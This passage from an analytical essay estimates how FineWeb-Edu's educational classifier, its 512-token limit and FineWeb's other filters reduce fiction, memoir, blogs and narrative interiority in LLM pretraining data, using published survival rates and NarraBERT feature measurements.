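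The score of a 4,000-word chapter depends on its first tenth, because the classifier doesn't process the rest. Novelists often use that tenth to establish a place and a date, and leave the decision that the chapter is about until the end. The evacuee's memoir could be included in full, even the homesickness and the strange bed, if it happened to open with a page on why the government emptied the cities. If it opened with the bed, an explanation of the policy 600 words later wouldn't raise its score. Similarly, the blogger's post about her father's dementia would probably score higher if it began with his symptoms than if it began with the night he went missing.

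The story doesn't always come first on a web page. Fan fiction usually starts with a summary, a list of characters and a note from the author. Project Gutenberg, a free online library of old books, puts a licence notice at the top of its files, and a table of contents often follows. On a page that holds an entire novel, this material may use up much of the 512 tokens before the first sentence of chapter one.

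The limit's one benefit for stories is that it lets some in by accident. A historical preface can raise a whole novel's score above the threshold. That score doesn't measure the novel's value as an example of how people behave, and a developer who wanted novels in the corpus couldn't rely on such cases.

### Subject or manner of telling

Under the prompt, a story loses points largely because it shows events and leaves the concepts unstated. The classifier can reproduce those lower scores only if the vector records how the page is written. If the vector mostly records the subject, the classifier will give a story about photosynthesis a score closer to that of a lesson on the same topic.

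The best available evidence comes from Wettig and colleagues, although they were testing something else. They computed vectors for a corpus of 200 billion tokens and had an algorithm sort the pages into 24 clusters with similar vectors. They then compared the clusters with their own labels for topic and format, using normalized mutual information:

NMI = 2 × I(C; T) / (H(C) + H(T))

H(C) is the uncertainty about which cluster a page is in, H(T) is the uncertainty about its topic, and I(C; T) is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The result is 0 if the clusters give no information about topic and 1 if clusters and topics match perfectly. It was 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for format. Using 576 clusters instead of 24 changed these figures by no more than 0.03.

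Even the 0.13 may overstate the link with format. Topic and format overlap somewhat (software pages are often documentation, for example), and the NMI between the two sets of labels is about 0.10, so clusters that followed topic alone would still match format a little.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. First, Wettig and colleagues used a different encoder, gte-base-en-v1.5, which accepts 8,192 tokens, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement with Snowflake's. Both are general-purpose text encoders of similar size, so a similar result seems likely. Second, and more seriously, clustering picks up only the broadest differences between vectors, whereas a regressor can give a small difference a large weight. If some combination of the 768 numbers separates dialogue from exposition, and Llama's scores differ between the two, training should find it. Hugging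 Face warns that the classifier "might overfit to academic looking content" at the higher scores, and whether a page looks academic depends partly on its writing style.

So the score probably depends on both, with subject having more influence than the prompt intended. As a result, two novels could score differently because of what their openings are about. Charles Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* opens with a chapter on England and France in 1775, covering kings, executions and highway robbery, before it introduces any characters. Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* opens with a wife telling her husband that someone has rented the big house nearby. Dickens's opening should have a vector close to those of history lessons, and it could plausibly pass. Austen's is close to family chat and gossip about neighbours, and it very likely fails. These are predictions that anyone with the classifier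 could quickly check.

Neither chapter teaches a school concept in the way the prompt asks, and neither is obviously more instructive as fiction. A filter that selects by subject would still let in more novels about wars and revolutions than about marriages, debts and quarrels between sisters, though most people's moral choices are of the second kind. Historical novels include those choices too, but their settings are also taught in school.

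### The same pages with other labels

NVIDIA built two more versions of the classifier, described in *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024). Both used the same 460,000 pages, the same frozen encoder and the same 20 epochs of training as the original, but one replaced Llama's labels with scores from Mixtral 8x22B and the other with scores from NVIDIA's own Nemotron-340B. This is close to a controlled experiment, so the differences between the versions should come mainly from the model that did the labelling.

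NVIDIA's *NemoCurator FineWeb Mixtral Edu Classifier* gives the example sentence "To make lemonade, you will need lemon juice, water, and sugar" a score of 1.09, which rounds to 1. The classifier accepts up to 512 tokens and labels raw scores of 2.5 and above "high_quality". A page scoring exactly 2.5 would therefore get that label even though its rounded score is 2, but this probably affects very few pages.

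Su and colleagues combined their two versions with a third classifier instead of relying on a fixed threshold. The third came from the DCLM project and was trained to recognise text resembling instruction data and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They ranked all the documents by each classifier's output and divided each ranking into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19. A document's final score was its highest group number. A memoir in groups 9, 11 and 18 would get 18, so a high ranking from one classifier was enough for a high score.

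The three disagree a good deal. Each put 5% of documents in its top group, so the combined top group would hold 5% of documents if all three had chosen the same ones, and at most 10% if the two NVIDIA versions had matched each other. It holds 12.6% of the tokens. This suggests that changing the labelling model changes which pages reach the top group, although the comparison is rough because the top documents may be longer than average.

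None of this is specific to stories. Taking the highest of three scores should help a genre on which the classifiers disagree, but it doesn't help one that all three rank low. Fiction may be such a genre, because two of the classifiers were trained to score educational value and the third to recognise helpful answers, and none was trained to favour stories. The two NVIDIA versions also share Snowflake's vectors and the 512-token limit. Training on new labels changes the weights, but it can't restore distinctions that the encoder has lost or scenes that come after the limit.

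### Errors near the threshold

For most fiction, the classifier's errors don't change the outcome. Llama and the classifier would both score a typical chapter 0 or 1, and either score excludes it. The errors matter for the few narrative pages that Llama would score 2 or 3.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 pages from a fan fiction site, Llama would give 10 a score of 3, 100 a score of 2, and the other 890 a lower score. At the average rates in the held-out test, the classifier would keep five or six of the pages scored 3, about seven of those scored 2, and about two of the rest. That makes about 15 pages, more than the 10 that Llama would have kept, and most of them are mistakes. When high scores are rare in a genre, even a low rate of false acceptance can account for most of the pages kept.

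If errors were random, they wouldn't reduce the amount of narrative in the corpus much. They would replace some stories with others, and a developer who cares about stories has no strong reason to prefer the ones Llama scored highly.

Systematic errors are more worrying. A chapter of fan fiction might explain how a criminal trial works, but its vector probably resembles those of thousands of other chapters about the same characters, nearly all of which Llama scored 0 or 1. The regressor has little other information, so it would predict something like the usual score for the genre, and the exceptional chapter would fail along with the others. In that case the average rates in the example are far too optimistic, and the classifier might keep none of the 1,000 pages. The war memoir is more likely to pass because its vector also resembles those of history lessons.

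Hugging Face didn't split its error counts by genre, so the size of this effect is unknown. It would be fairly easy to measure, because the labelled pages, the educational classifier and the WebOrganizer format classifiers are all public. A researcher could take the pages labelled Creative Writing or Personal Blog that Llama scored 3 and count how many the classifier keeps. A figure well below 55% would mean that the classifier adds its own penalty to the one in the prompt.

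Lowering the threshold to 2 removes most of this risk. At that threshold, the classifier kept 98% of the pages that Llama scored 3, because such a page fails only if the classifier's score is more than 1.5 points below Llama's, rather than more than half a point. But it also kept 12% of the pages that Llama scored 1, and there are a great many such pages.

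## How much fiction, blogging and memoir is left at each threshold

Nobody seems to have published a count of the fiction in FineWeb-Edu. The closest measurement comes from Wettig and colleagues, who ranked a different collection of web pages with the educational classifier and kept the top 15%. This kept about 10% of the creative writing, 11% of the personal blogs and 31% of the nonfiction by professional writers. Scaling these results to FineWeb suggests that a threshold of 3 keeps roughly 6% of creative writing. A threshold of 2 might keep a quarter, but that estimate is much less certain.

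These are all percentages of the text that was available to score, and a lot of fiction wasn't.

### Stories that never reach the classifier

FineWeb contains only web pages that Common Crawl saved. Most novels and memoirs from the last hundred years are still in copyright and aren't on the open web, except as sample chapters and pirated copies, so most of their text is missing before any educational filtering. Older books are free on sites such as Project Gutenberg, so the whole novels in FineWeb are probably mostly old ones. Penedo and colleagues suggest adding books as one way to improve both of their datasets.

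Fan fiction ought to be better represented, because most of it is free to read online. One of the largest archives is Archive of Our Own (AO3). The non-profit that runs it, the Organization for Transformative Works, says in *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* that AO3's works were in Common Crawl's data. In December 2022 the organization added code asking Common Crawl not to scrape the site again, but it can't withdraw the copies already taken.

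Such requests usually go in a file called robots.txt, which lists what crawlers may visit. Common Crawl reports in *What is a Crawler?* that its crawler obeys these files. Liu et al. (2025) describe compliance with robots.txt as voluntary and unenforceable. Services such as Cloudflare can block crawlers outright, but few sites used them for this at the time of Liu et al.'s study.

Most of FineWeb's Common Crawl snapshots should predate AO3's request. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025), a paper about another very large web corpus, counts 89 snapshots from 2013 to the end of 2022. FineWeb uses 96 that run into 2024, so only about seven should date from after the request. AO3 stories are therefore probably in FineWeb, though how many is unknown.

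Indirect evidence suggests that fan fiction reached earlier models this way. UBC Allard School of Law's *AO3 vs AI* describes a writing tool built on GPT-3 whose output showed an odd familiarity with the "Omegaverse", an erotic trope with its own vocabulary that is rarely found outside fan fiction. GPT-3 is older than FineWeb, so the case shows only that web crawls had picked up such stories.

FanFiction.net and Wattpad, two other big story sites, don't seem to have made comparable statements. Every page in FineWeb comes with its web address, so anyone could easily count the pages from each site.

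Future corpora may have less text to draw on. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from addresses that had barred Common Crawl by August 2025. The sample covered only the million most popular domains, so it omits many small personal blogs, whose owners may never have thought about crawlers.

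FineWeb's adult-site blocklist may also remove some fiction. It filters by address, so it blocks every story on a listed site, including those with no sexual content, but lets through explicit stories on unlisted general archives. Penedo and colleagues don't report which fiction sites, if any, the list blocks.

Swearing is less likely to get a page removed from FineWeb than from some other corpora. C4, an older web corpus, drops any page with even one word from a list of obscenities. Penedo and colleagues adopted some of C4's rules for FineWeb, but not this one. Hojel and colleagues reject most pages with more than ten listed words, regardless of length, even though ten obscenities are a lot for a blog post and few for a 300-page war novel.

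### Verse, songs and dialogue

FineWeb's three final rules drop pages based on characteristics of their lines. Penedo and colleagues tested the rules on one 2019 snapshot, where together they removed about 22% of tokens.

| A page is dropped if | Tokens removed | Creative writing most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation | about 10% | free verse, song lyrics |
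| too much of its text is in repeated lines | about 12% | songs with a chorus, play scripts |
| at least 67% of its lines are under 30 characters | under 4% | short-lined verse |

Song lyrics can break all three rules. In a 28-line song with a four-line chorus that appears three times, at least eight lines are repeats, more than a quarter of the total. A Shakespeare sonnet should pass, since its lines are about 40 characters long and several end in a full stop or question mark. "Mary Had a Little Lamb" could fail on line length if it were alone on a page, even though it is well suited to primary schools.

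Dialogue rarely causes a page from a novel to be filtered out. When each paragraph is a line, a reply such as "'No,' she said." makes a very short line, but a chapter would fail only if two thirds of its paragraphs were that short. Dialogue should also pass the punctuation rule, because speech in a novel nearly always ends with a punctuation mark.

It is harder to say whether play scripts would pass. They often put the speaker's name on its own line, so the same few lines recur throughout. If the names average 8 characters and the speeches 100, about 7% of the text is repeated lines. Penedo and colleagues give the limit for repeated text as 10% in their main text, which such a script would pass, and as 1% in their table of tested rules, which it would fail.

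These rules therefore probably removed a good deal of poetry and song from FineWeb but little prose fiction. Stories are missing mainly because Common Crawl never saved them or because their educational scores were too low.

### What a 15% cut keeps

Wettig and colleagues started with 1.6 trillion tokens of raw Common Crawl text and reduced it to 200 billion by applying simple quality rules and removing duplicates. They labeled every page by topic and format with their WebOrganizer classifiers and scored it with Hugging Face's educational classifier. They then took the highest-scoring pages until they had 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the filtered text. They therefore selected pages by rank rather than by a fixed score.

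The survival rates here are calculated from the published shares of each topic and format before and after the cut. For example, the rate for Creative Writing is 15% × 1.3 / 1.9, or about 10%.

| Label | Share before | Share after | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Formats* | | | |
| Creative Writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 10% |
| Personal Blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 11% |
| Nonfiction Writing | 6.6% | 13.7% | 31% |
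| About pages on personal sites | 1.1% | 0.2% | 3% |
| Knowledge Article (such as Wikipedia) | 3.6% | 15.2% | 63% |
| *Topics* | | | |
| Literature | 4.9% | 5.9% | 18% |
| Social Life | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 3% |
| **Whole corpus** | 100% | 100% | 15% |

Creative Writing fell from about 3.8 billion tokens to 390 million. Its share fell by about a third, a smaller drop than might be expected from the annotation prompt. Model-based filtering does not always reduce the share, since the DCLM filter raised it to 5.4% on the same corpus.

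Personal Blog was still the largest format after the FineWeb-Edu cut, slightly ahead of Knowledge Article. A blog post can explain how to prune roses without telling a story, and posts of that kind presumably scored highest.

Creative Writing, Personal Blog and Nonfiction Writing together made up 31.4% of the text before the cut and 31.2% after it, but the filter shifted much of that share from amateur to professional writing. If memoir by established authors is as instructive about people as a stranger's blog, a model may not lose much from this shift. However, Nonfiction Writing also covers editorials and essays, so the professional text that gained share may not be memoir.

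"About" pages on personal sites, where people describe themselves, almost vanished. The two shares used to calculate their survival rate are small and rounded to one decimal place, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to nearly 4%.

Social Life, which covers family, friends, relationships and community, lost 96% of its text. Only five of the 24 topics lost a larger proportion, including Entertainment and Games. History, which includes geography and archaeology, kept about 60% of its text and roughly quadrupled its share of the total. This contrast fits the earlier guess that the classifier scores a novel about a revolution higher than one about a marriage.

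### Why 10% is higher than expected

A typical novel chapter should score 0 or 1 under the prompt, and fan fiction should score 0. These expected scores do not explain where the surviving 10% comes from.

A cut at 15% falls somewhere between thresholds 2 and 3, if this corpus scores much like FineWeb. In Hugging Face's held-out test, a threshold of 2 kept 12% of the pages that Llama had scored 1, while a threshold of 3 kept only 0.3%. If Llama would score every page of creative writing 1, a cut between those thresholds would probably keep a few per cent of that writing. A survival rate of 10% suggests that Llama would score a fair number of the pages 2 or higher.

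The surviving texts probably include fables with a stated moral, historical stories, and classic poems on study sites. Some old novels may have been kept because a scholarly introduction filled the first 512 tokens. If texts like these make up most of the surviving 10%, a modern short story about two friends falling out is much less likely to be kept than the average text in its format.

Labelling mistakes could also account for part of Creative Writing's 1.3% share of the filtered corpus. The format classifier agreed with the large model used to train it on 91.8% of the pages where that model was at least 75% confident, a condition that excludes about a fifth of pages. For the hardest format, agreement was 80.5%. Such errors matter most for small categories. If the classifier mislabelled 0.5% of the other pages in the filtered corpus, measured by tokens, as Creative Writing, those pages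 would make up over a third of the 1.3%.

### Poems, memoirs and love stories under the wrong heading

Wettig and colleagues don't report how much of their Creative Writing category is poems and song lyrics. If these made up half of the tokens and none survived, the survival rate for stories would be about 20%. If they survived at a higher rate than stories, the rate for stories would be below 10%. The published figure covers the whole category, so it isn't a reliable estimate for novels.

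The survival rate of memoir is harder to determine, because memoir is only one of several genres under Nonfiction Writing. If a tenth of that text were memoir and none of it survived, the other nine tenths would need a survival rate of about 35% to produce the overall 31%. If all the memoir survived, the rest would need about 23%. Neither rate seems absurd, so we can infer almost nothing about memoir from the 31%. The table also doesn't show that memoirs survive at three times the rate of blogs, since amateurs' memoirs may be part of the 11%.

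The rise in Literature from 4.9% to 5.9% doesn't show that fiction's share grew, because WebOrganizer labels stories by subject. A chapter about a courtship would normally be labelled Social Life, where only 4% of the text survived filtering.

What one would really like is a survival rate for each combination of topic and format. Wettig and colleagues don't publish one for the filtered corpus. A crude substitute is to multiply the amplification factors:

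survival of Creative Writing about Social Life ≈ 15% × 0.68 × 0.27 ≈ 3%

survival of Creative Writing about History ≈ 15% × 0.68 × 4.0 ≈ 41%

This assumes that the filter penalises the creative format equally in every topic, and nobody has tested that. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are nearly independent across the unfiltered corpus, but the filter could still penalise some combinations more than others. For instance, the classifier might score historical fiction especially low because it lacks the headings and dates of a history lesson. Even so, the difference between 3% and 41% is large enough to suggest that no single survival rate describes fiction well.

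### From 15% to thresholds of 2 and 3

FineWeb's threshold of 2 keeps 36% of the text and its threshold of 3 keeps just under 9%, so the 15% cut lies between them. If the two corpora have similar scores, any page that passes at 3 would also pass the 15% cut, and any page that passes the 15% cut would also pass at 2. About 10% of creative writing survives the 15% cut, so at most about 10% can survive at 3 and at least about 10% must survive at 2, though these limits are loose.

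As a simple estimate, if the amplification factors stay the same, Creative Writing would make up 1.3% of the text at either threshold. That assumption is plausible at a threshold of 3, which is fairly close to the 15% cut, but it can't hold for every format at 2. Knowledge Article has a factor of 4.2, and 4.2 × 36% is about 150%, so the filter would have to keep more articles than there were. Factors have to move towards 1 as a filter loosens, because a filter that kept everything would leave each format's share of the text unchanged.

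Another method assumes that scores within each format follow a bell curve, with the same spread as the whole corpus but a different average. The calculation for a format is:

survival = 1 − Φ(z + d)

A format's survival rate is 1 − Φ(z + d), where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The cut is z standard deviations above the corpus average, and the format's average is d standard deviations below it. For a cut that keeps the top 15% of the corpus, z is 1.04. Creative Writing's survival rate at that cut is 10.3%, which corresponds to a z + d of 1.27, so d is 0.23. At a threshold of 3, z is 1.36, so z + d is 1.59 and 5.6% of Creative Writing survives. At a threshold of 2, z is 0.36 and 28% survives.

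The next table gives the range between the two methods, assuming that FineWeb has the same mixture of text as the WebOrganizer corpus. Social Life is a topic, so its text overlaps with the three formats and shouldn't be added to them.

| Label | In FineWeb | Left at threshold 2 | Left at threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing | 285 billion tokens | 70–80 billion (25–28%) | 16–17 billion (6%) |
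| Personal Blog | 3.4 trillion | 870–980 billion (25–28%) | 200–210 billion (6%) |
| Nonfiction Writing | 990 billion | 570–740 billion (57–75%) | 180–205 billion (18–21%) |
| Social Life | 720 billion | 70–105 billion (10–14%) | 14–17 billion (2%) |

On these figures, pages that score exactly 2 hold around 55 to 65 billion tokens of creative writing, three or four times as much as FineWeb-Edu does, so lowering the threshold to 2 would be an easy way to get stories back.

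The bell curve may overestimate how much creative writing survives at a threshold of 2, though. If creative writing falls into two groups, with most pages scoring 0 or 1 and a small set of fables, historical tales and annotated classics scoring near 3, then lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 would add few stories. Survival might rise only from 8% to 15%. The readings of the annotation prompt suggest this split, so the true figure for a threshold of 2 could well be below the range in the table.

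The narrow ranges at a threshold of 3 aren't a strong reason for confidence either. They show only that two methods agree when neither has to extrapolate far. The starting mixture is a bigger worry. Its pages come from the DCLM project's pool, which ends in 2022, before AO3's request. The text was also extracted with a different tool, and Wettig and colleagues didn't apply FineWeb's rules on line shape. If those rules removed a lot of lyrics, FineWeb has less creative writing to start with. The token counts could easily be off by a factor of two.

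The share of text that passes the filter has also risen over time. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* scored 10,000 extracts from each FineWeb release since 2015 and found that 8.3% of tokens scored at least 3 before 2022, compared with 9.7% since then. The increase is small relative to the other uncertainties, and it could reflect a change in what people publish or in what Common Crawl collects.

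### Is 16 billion tokens a lot?

At 100,000 tokens per novel, 16 billion tokens is the length of 160,000 novels, but much of it is probably repetition. FineWeb removes near-copies within each snapshot but not between snapshots, so a story that stays online for years can appear dozens of times. When Penedo and colleagues tried removing copies across all snapshots, 4 trillion tokens remained instead of 20 trillion, which means each text appears about five times on average. If creative writing is repeated at the average rate, FineWeb-Edu has about 3 billion tokens of distinct creative writing, including poems and lyrics. Famous old stories may repeat far more often, since many sites copy them and leave them up.

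The loss looks smaller for a developer with a fixed training budget. Hugging Face trained its larger comparison models on 350 billion tokens. At the WebOrganizer shares, that much FineWeb would include about 6.7 billion tokens of creative writing, and the same amount of FineWeb-Edu would include about 4.6 billion. Blogs would drop from 80 billion tokens to 57 billion. The model would train on about 30% less of each, even though the filter removes around 94% of both.

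The larger loss matters when a developer wants to train for trillions of tokens. FineWeb-Edu then runs out, and the developer has to repeat the same stories or find others elsewhere. The remaining stories are also unrepresentative, which a bigger training budget doesn't correct.

### The Romanian study and Essential-Web

Two other projects have labelled web pages in ways that could allow a direct count, though neither has reported one. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2026), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, applied the FineWeb-Edu scale to the Romanian part of FineWeb2, FineWeb's multilingual successor. They used Google's Gemma 3 to label over a million pages with an educational score, a WebOrganizer topic and format, and the level of schooling a reader would need, then trained a small model to label the rest.

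| Lowest score kept | Tokens | Pages | Average tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 31.6 billion | 18.7 million | 1,690 |
| 2.5 | 22.6 billion | 12.0 million | 1,880 |
| 3.0 | 15.2 billion | 7.3 million | 2,090 |
| 3.5 | 9.2 billion | 3.9 million | 2,350 |
| 4.0 | 2.7 billion | 1.0 million | 2,660 |

The half-point steps suggest that the scores are unrounded. FineWeb-Edu's threshold of 3 is in practice a raw score just above 2.5, so the 2.5 row is the nearest equivalent. Raising the raw threshold from 2.5 to 3.0 removes another third of the text, so rounding alone can determine whether a borderline genre is kept. Higher-scoring pages are also longer on average, which suggests that length alone doesn't lower a chapter's score.

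For their final dataset, the team used a cutoff of 3.5 and truncated every page to at most 4,096 tokens, so a long story could pass the cutoff but lose its ending. Truncation removed about 30% of the text that had passed.

Negoiță and colleagues didn't publish the share of each format, but they do report how filtering changed the reading levels. Before filtering, over 80% of the text was at primary or middle school level. The 3.5 cutoff removed most of the preschool and primary text and left a larger share at higher levels. This is odd for a scale that rates how useful a page would be to young pupils. A bedtime story is presumably labelled preschool or primary, so it belongs to the group the filter cut most. The same labels probably also cover adverts and celebrity gossip, so the result can't show how many bedtime stories were removed.

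Their topic comparison suggests that genre estimates from one corpus may not apply to another. Food and dining made up a similar share of the Romanian and English text before filtering, but the Romanian classifier raised that share and the English one lowered it, even though both teams had started from the same scale. The share of stories might also rise in one corpus and fall in another.

Essential-Web is much larger, with 24 trillion tokens on 23.6 billion pages. Hojel and colleagues labelled every page with WebOrganizer's formats and with a simpler set of types that includes "Literary / Creative", but their paper doesn't report how many pages have each label. Each page also has an education level, from general audience to graduate. This measures how much a reader needs to know, not how much the page teaches, so a picture book and a horoscope would both be for a general audience. Tabulating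 the labels would therefore show how much creative writing is on the web, but not how much of it would pass at a threshold of 3.

Hojel and colleagues also had six people label 1,150 pages for subject, format, depth of reasoning and education level. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

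A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Averaged over the four kinds of label, agreement between pairs of people was only moderate, between 0.38 and 0.54. The paper doesn't report human agreement on format separately, but if people often disagree about what kind of page they are reading, any count of "creative writing" depends somewhat on who decides what belongs in that category.

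A direct count would still take little compute. Wettig and colleagues labeled each page in their 200-billion-token corpus by format, scored it with the educational classifier, and released the annotated corpus. Counting the Creative Writing tokens with raw scores of at least 1.5, and those with raw scores above 2.5, would replace the bell-curve estimate with a measurement for that corpus. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb took 6,000 processor-hours, so scoring a random sample of 10 billion would take about four. The format classifier would also have to run on the sample to identify the creative writing, which should come to around 190 million tokens.

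## How much of what is left is about agents, motives and moral choice

An exact count of Creative Writing tokens would not show how much of FineWeb-Edu depicts people wanting things and deciding what to do. Filtering probably reduces the amount of text that shows what someone thinks and feels, although the change in formats explains only a small drop. Nobody seems to have measured how much of any pretraining corpus depicts moral choice.

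A format label is a poor guide to how much a text deals with agents, motives and moral choice. WebOrganizer puts recipes under Tutorial, but a recipe that opens with a long story about a family feud could be labeled either Tutorial or Personal Blog. A Knowledge Article about a mutiny may describe harder choices than most short stories do, while a poem labeled Creative Writing may describe snow and have no characters at all.

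### A scale and twelve features

Because narrativity is a matter of degree, researchers can turn it into a number. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, use a single score:

narrativity = (agency + events + world) / 3

Three scores, each from 1 to 5, measure how prominent the people living through the events are (agency), how clearly the text orders what happens (events), and how vividly a reader can imagine the place (world). Their average is useful for separating stories from other text, but it hides how much agency contributes. A diary entry with 5 for agency, 2 for events and 2 for world averages 3, as does a chronicle of a siege that scores 1, 4 and 4 and describes almost no one's thoughts.

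Johnson and colleagues keep the parts separate. Their definition of narrative requires an agent's perspective and a grounded setting as well as events, and they break it down into 12 features:

| Group | Feature | The score is high when |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Focalization | events come through one person's perceptions |
| | Emotion | someone's feelings are central |
| | Cognition | someone's thoughts, reasons or goals are central |
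| | Change of state | someone's condition changes |
| | Conflict | someone struggles with others, themselves or the world |
| Setting | Concreteness | the text describes things a reader can picture |
| | Temporal grounding | the reader knows the year, season or hour |
| | Spatial grounding | the reader knows the country, street or room |
| | Sensory detail | sights, sounds or smells are central |
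| Events | Temporal sequencing | neighbouring events have a clear order |
| | Causal density | neighbouring events cause or enable each other |
| | Event density | many events occur per token |

*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, a survey from February 2026, reported that no known study had measured the narrative text in pretraining data. Johnson and colleagues measured it a few months later in text from Dolma, the open corpus built with rules instead of a model-based quality filter.

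The team cut the text into three-sentence passages. One member labelled 400 of these by hand, and two other people relabelled some of them. The team measured agreement on agency and setting with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The team then had Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, label two sets of 25,000 passages. They used the labels to train two small classifiers, together called NarraBERT. One scores agency and setting, and the other classifies how events relate.

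| Agency feature | Between people | Gemma and people | NarraBERT and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focalization | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Emotion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Cognition | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Change of state | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Conflict | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

These figures are good for such subjective judgements. NarraBERT matches the hand labels nearly as well as people match each other, though it does worse on change of state and on sensory detail, where its alpha is only 0.52. For the order and causes of events, its average F1 is 0.75, compared with 0.78 for Gemma. The hand labels come mainly from one person, so a reader with a different idea of what makes conflict "central" might agree less with NarraBERT.

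### What the 13 million passages contain

NarraBERT scored about 13 million passages from 3.7 million documents to produce the NarraDolma dataset. The five agency scores cluster near 1, the lowest possible value, while the setting scores spread across the scale. Web text contains many dates and place names, but few passages focus on what somebody is going through.

The agency scores are low even though the sample favours narrative. Three quarters of the passages came from a pool that a separate narrative classifier had scored above 0.5. A random sample of web text would presumably score even lower on agency, so descriptions of inner lives are scarce before any educational filter is applied. Because of this sampling, NarraDolma can't be used to estimate how common narrative is on the web, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge.

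Focalization, emotion and cognition have an average correlation of 0.75, with the highest, 0.82, between focalization and cognition. It is therefore reasonable to treat the three as one quality, interiority. Interiority has a slight negative correlation with temporal and spatial grounding (−0.23). Conflict is only loosely related to interiority, and correlates with change of state and event density at around 0.5. Pages about crime and law, for example, have high conflict but low focalization.

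Reddit and Project Gutenberg score high on focalization and conflict and lower on temporal grounding, and Wikipedia has the opposite profile. Among topics, Social Life and Literature score high on focalization, while History scores low on it and high on temporal grounding. Among formats, Creative Writing, Personal Blog, User Review and Comment Section score high on focalization. Someone complaining about a hotel in a review, for example, is usually describing what happened to them and how they felt.

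Pages in the same category often differ widely from these averages. Johnson and colleagues measured the spread within each category, on a scale where 1 is the spread of the whole corpus. It averages 0.96 within sources, 0.92 within topics and 0.89 within formats. Squaring 0.89 gives 0.79, so a page's format accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in a typical feature. Creative Writing has a spread of 1.01, about the same as the whole corpus, whereas software documentation has 0.31. A developer who adds more creative writing therefore can't be sure what kind of narrative it will contain.

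Johnson and colleagues also argue that narrative features don't just reflect a document's subject. They mapped 20,000 documents by their embeddings, with similar vectors close together, and coloured the map by each feature in turn. Each feature made a different pattern, which shows that the features differ from one another but is weaker evidence that they are independent of subject. If a feature makes a visible pattern, neighbouring documents must share its value to some extent, so an embedding-based filter such as the educational classifier could pick it up.

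### From formats to interiority

NarraDolma has no educational scores, and Johnson and colleagues didn't examine a filtered corpus. To estimate what filtering does to interiority, one has to combine their profiles with the format shares that Wettig and colleagues measured before and after the 15% cut. The change in a corpus's average focalization has two parts:

change = Σ (w′ − w) × m + Σ w′ × (m′ − m)

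Here w and w′ are a format's share before and after filtering, m and m′ are its average focalization before and after, and Σ sums over all formats. The first sum is the effect of changing the mix of formats, and the second is the effect of selecting pages within each format.

Published figures allow a rough estimate of the first sum. The four formats with high focalization fell from 35.0% of the text to 22.1%. User reviews almost disappeared, and comment sections fell by nearly half. The estimate assumes that these formats average one standard deviation more focalization than the rest, which is about the largest gap possible for groups of this size if format explains a fifth of the variation. The corpus average then drops by 0.129 × 1, or about 0.13 standard deviations, a modest change for a filter that discards 85% of the text. On a bell curve, that would move the average page from the 50th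 percentile to about the 45th.

Several assumptions sit underneath this estimate:

- **The formats have similar profiles in both corpora.** Both consist largely of Common Crawl text, but NarraDolma's extra narrative may distort the averages. A tutorial passage that got through the narrative classifier is probably an unusual one, so the real gap between formats could be wider.
- **The labels mean the same thing.** Wettig and colleagues classified pages from their text and web address. Johnson and colleagues applied the same classifier to one three-sentence passage per document, and three sentences of memoir can easily look like a novel.
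- **No other format scores as high.** Nonfiction Writing is the main worry because it includes memoirs and its share doubled. If it scored as high as blogs, the combined share would fall from 41.6% to 35.8%. The drop in focalization would shrink by more than half, but it would still be a drop.
- **A threshold of 3 works like a 15% cut.** It is stricter, so the change should go the same way and somewhat further. At a threshold of 2 it should be smaller.

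The mix of topics changed in a similar way. Social Life and Literature together fell from 9.7% of the text to 7.2%, while History, which has low focalization, rose from about 2% to 9%. This shift overlaps with the change in formats, so the two effects can't be added together.

The evidence on conflict is weaker. Knowledge Article, the format that covers Wikipedia, quadrupled its share, and Wikipedia scores low on conflict. Crime and law, which scores high, shrank from 3.1% to 2.2%. Both changes suggest less conflict. But the filter also favours history, and an account of a siege or a strike contains plenty of opposition even if it describes no one's feelings. A small fall in conflict seems slightly more likely than a rise.

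The second sum, the choice of pages within each format, could easily be larger than the first. Wettig and colleagues trained one model on pages selected by the educational classifier and another on random pages in the same proportions of topic and format. They then measured each model's perplexity, or how badly it predicts a text, on ordinary pages from the unfiltered corpus. Perplexity was 12.1 for a model trained on unfiltered text, 12.9 for the model trained on random pages in the matched proportions, and 14.7 for the model trained on the classifier's selection. So less than a third of the filter's departure from ordinary web text comes from the mixture of topics and formats, and most of the rest comes from which pages it picks within them.

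Even a weak correlation between the educational score and focalization within a format would matter. Keeping the top 15% by a score shifts the average of any other quality by about 1.55 × r standard deviations, where r is the correlation between the two. Focalization has a spread of 0.89 within the average format, so a correlation of 0.09 would cancel the whole drop caused by the changed mixture of formats. A correlation of −0.2 would lower focalization by another 0.28 standard deviations, tripling the drop.

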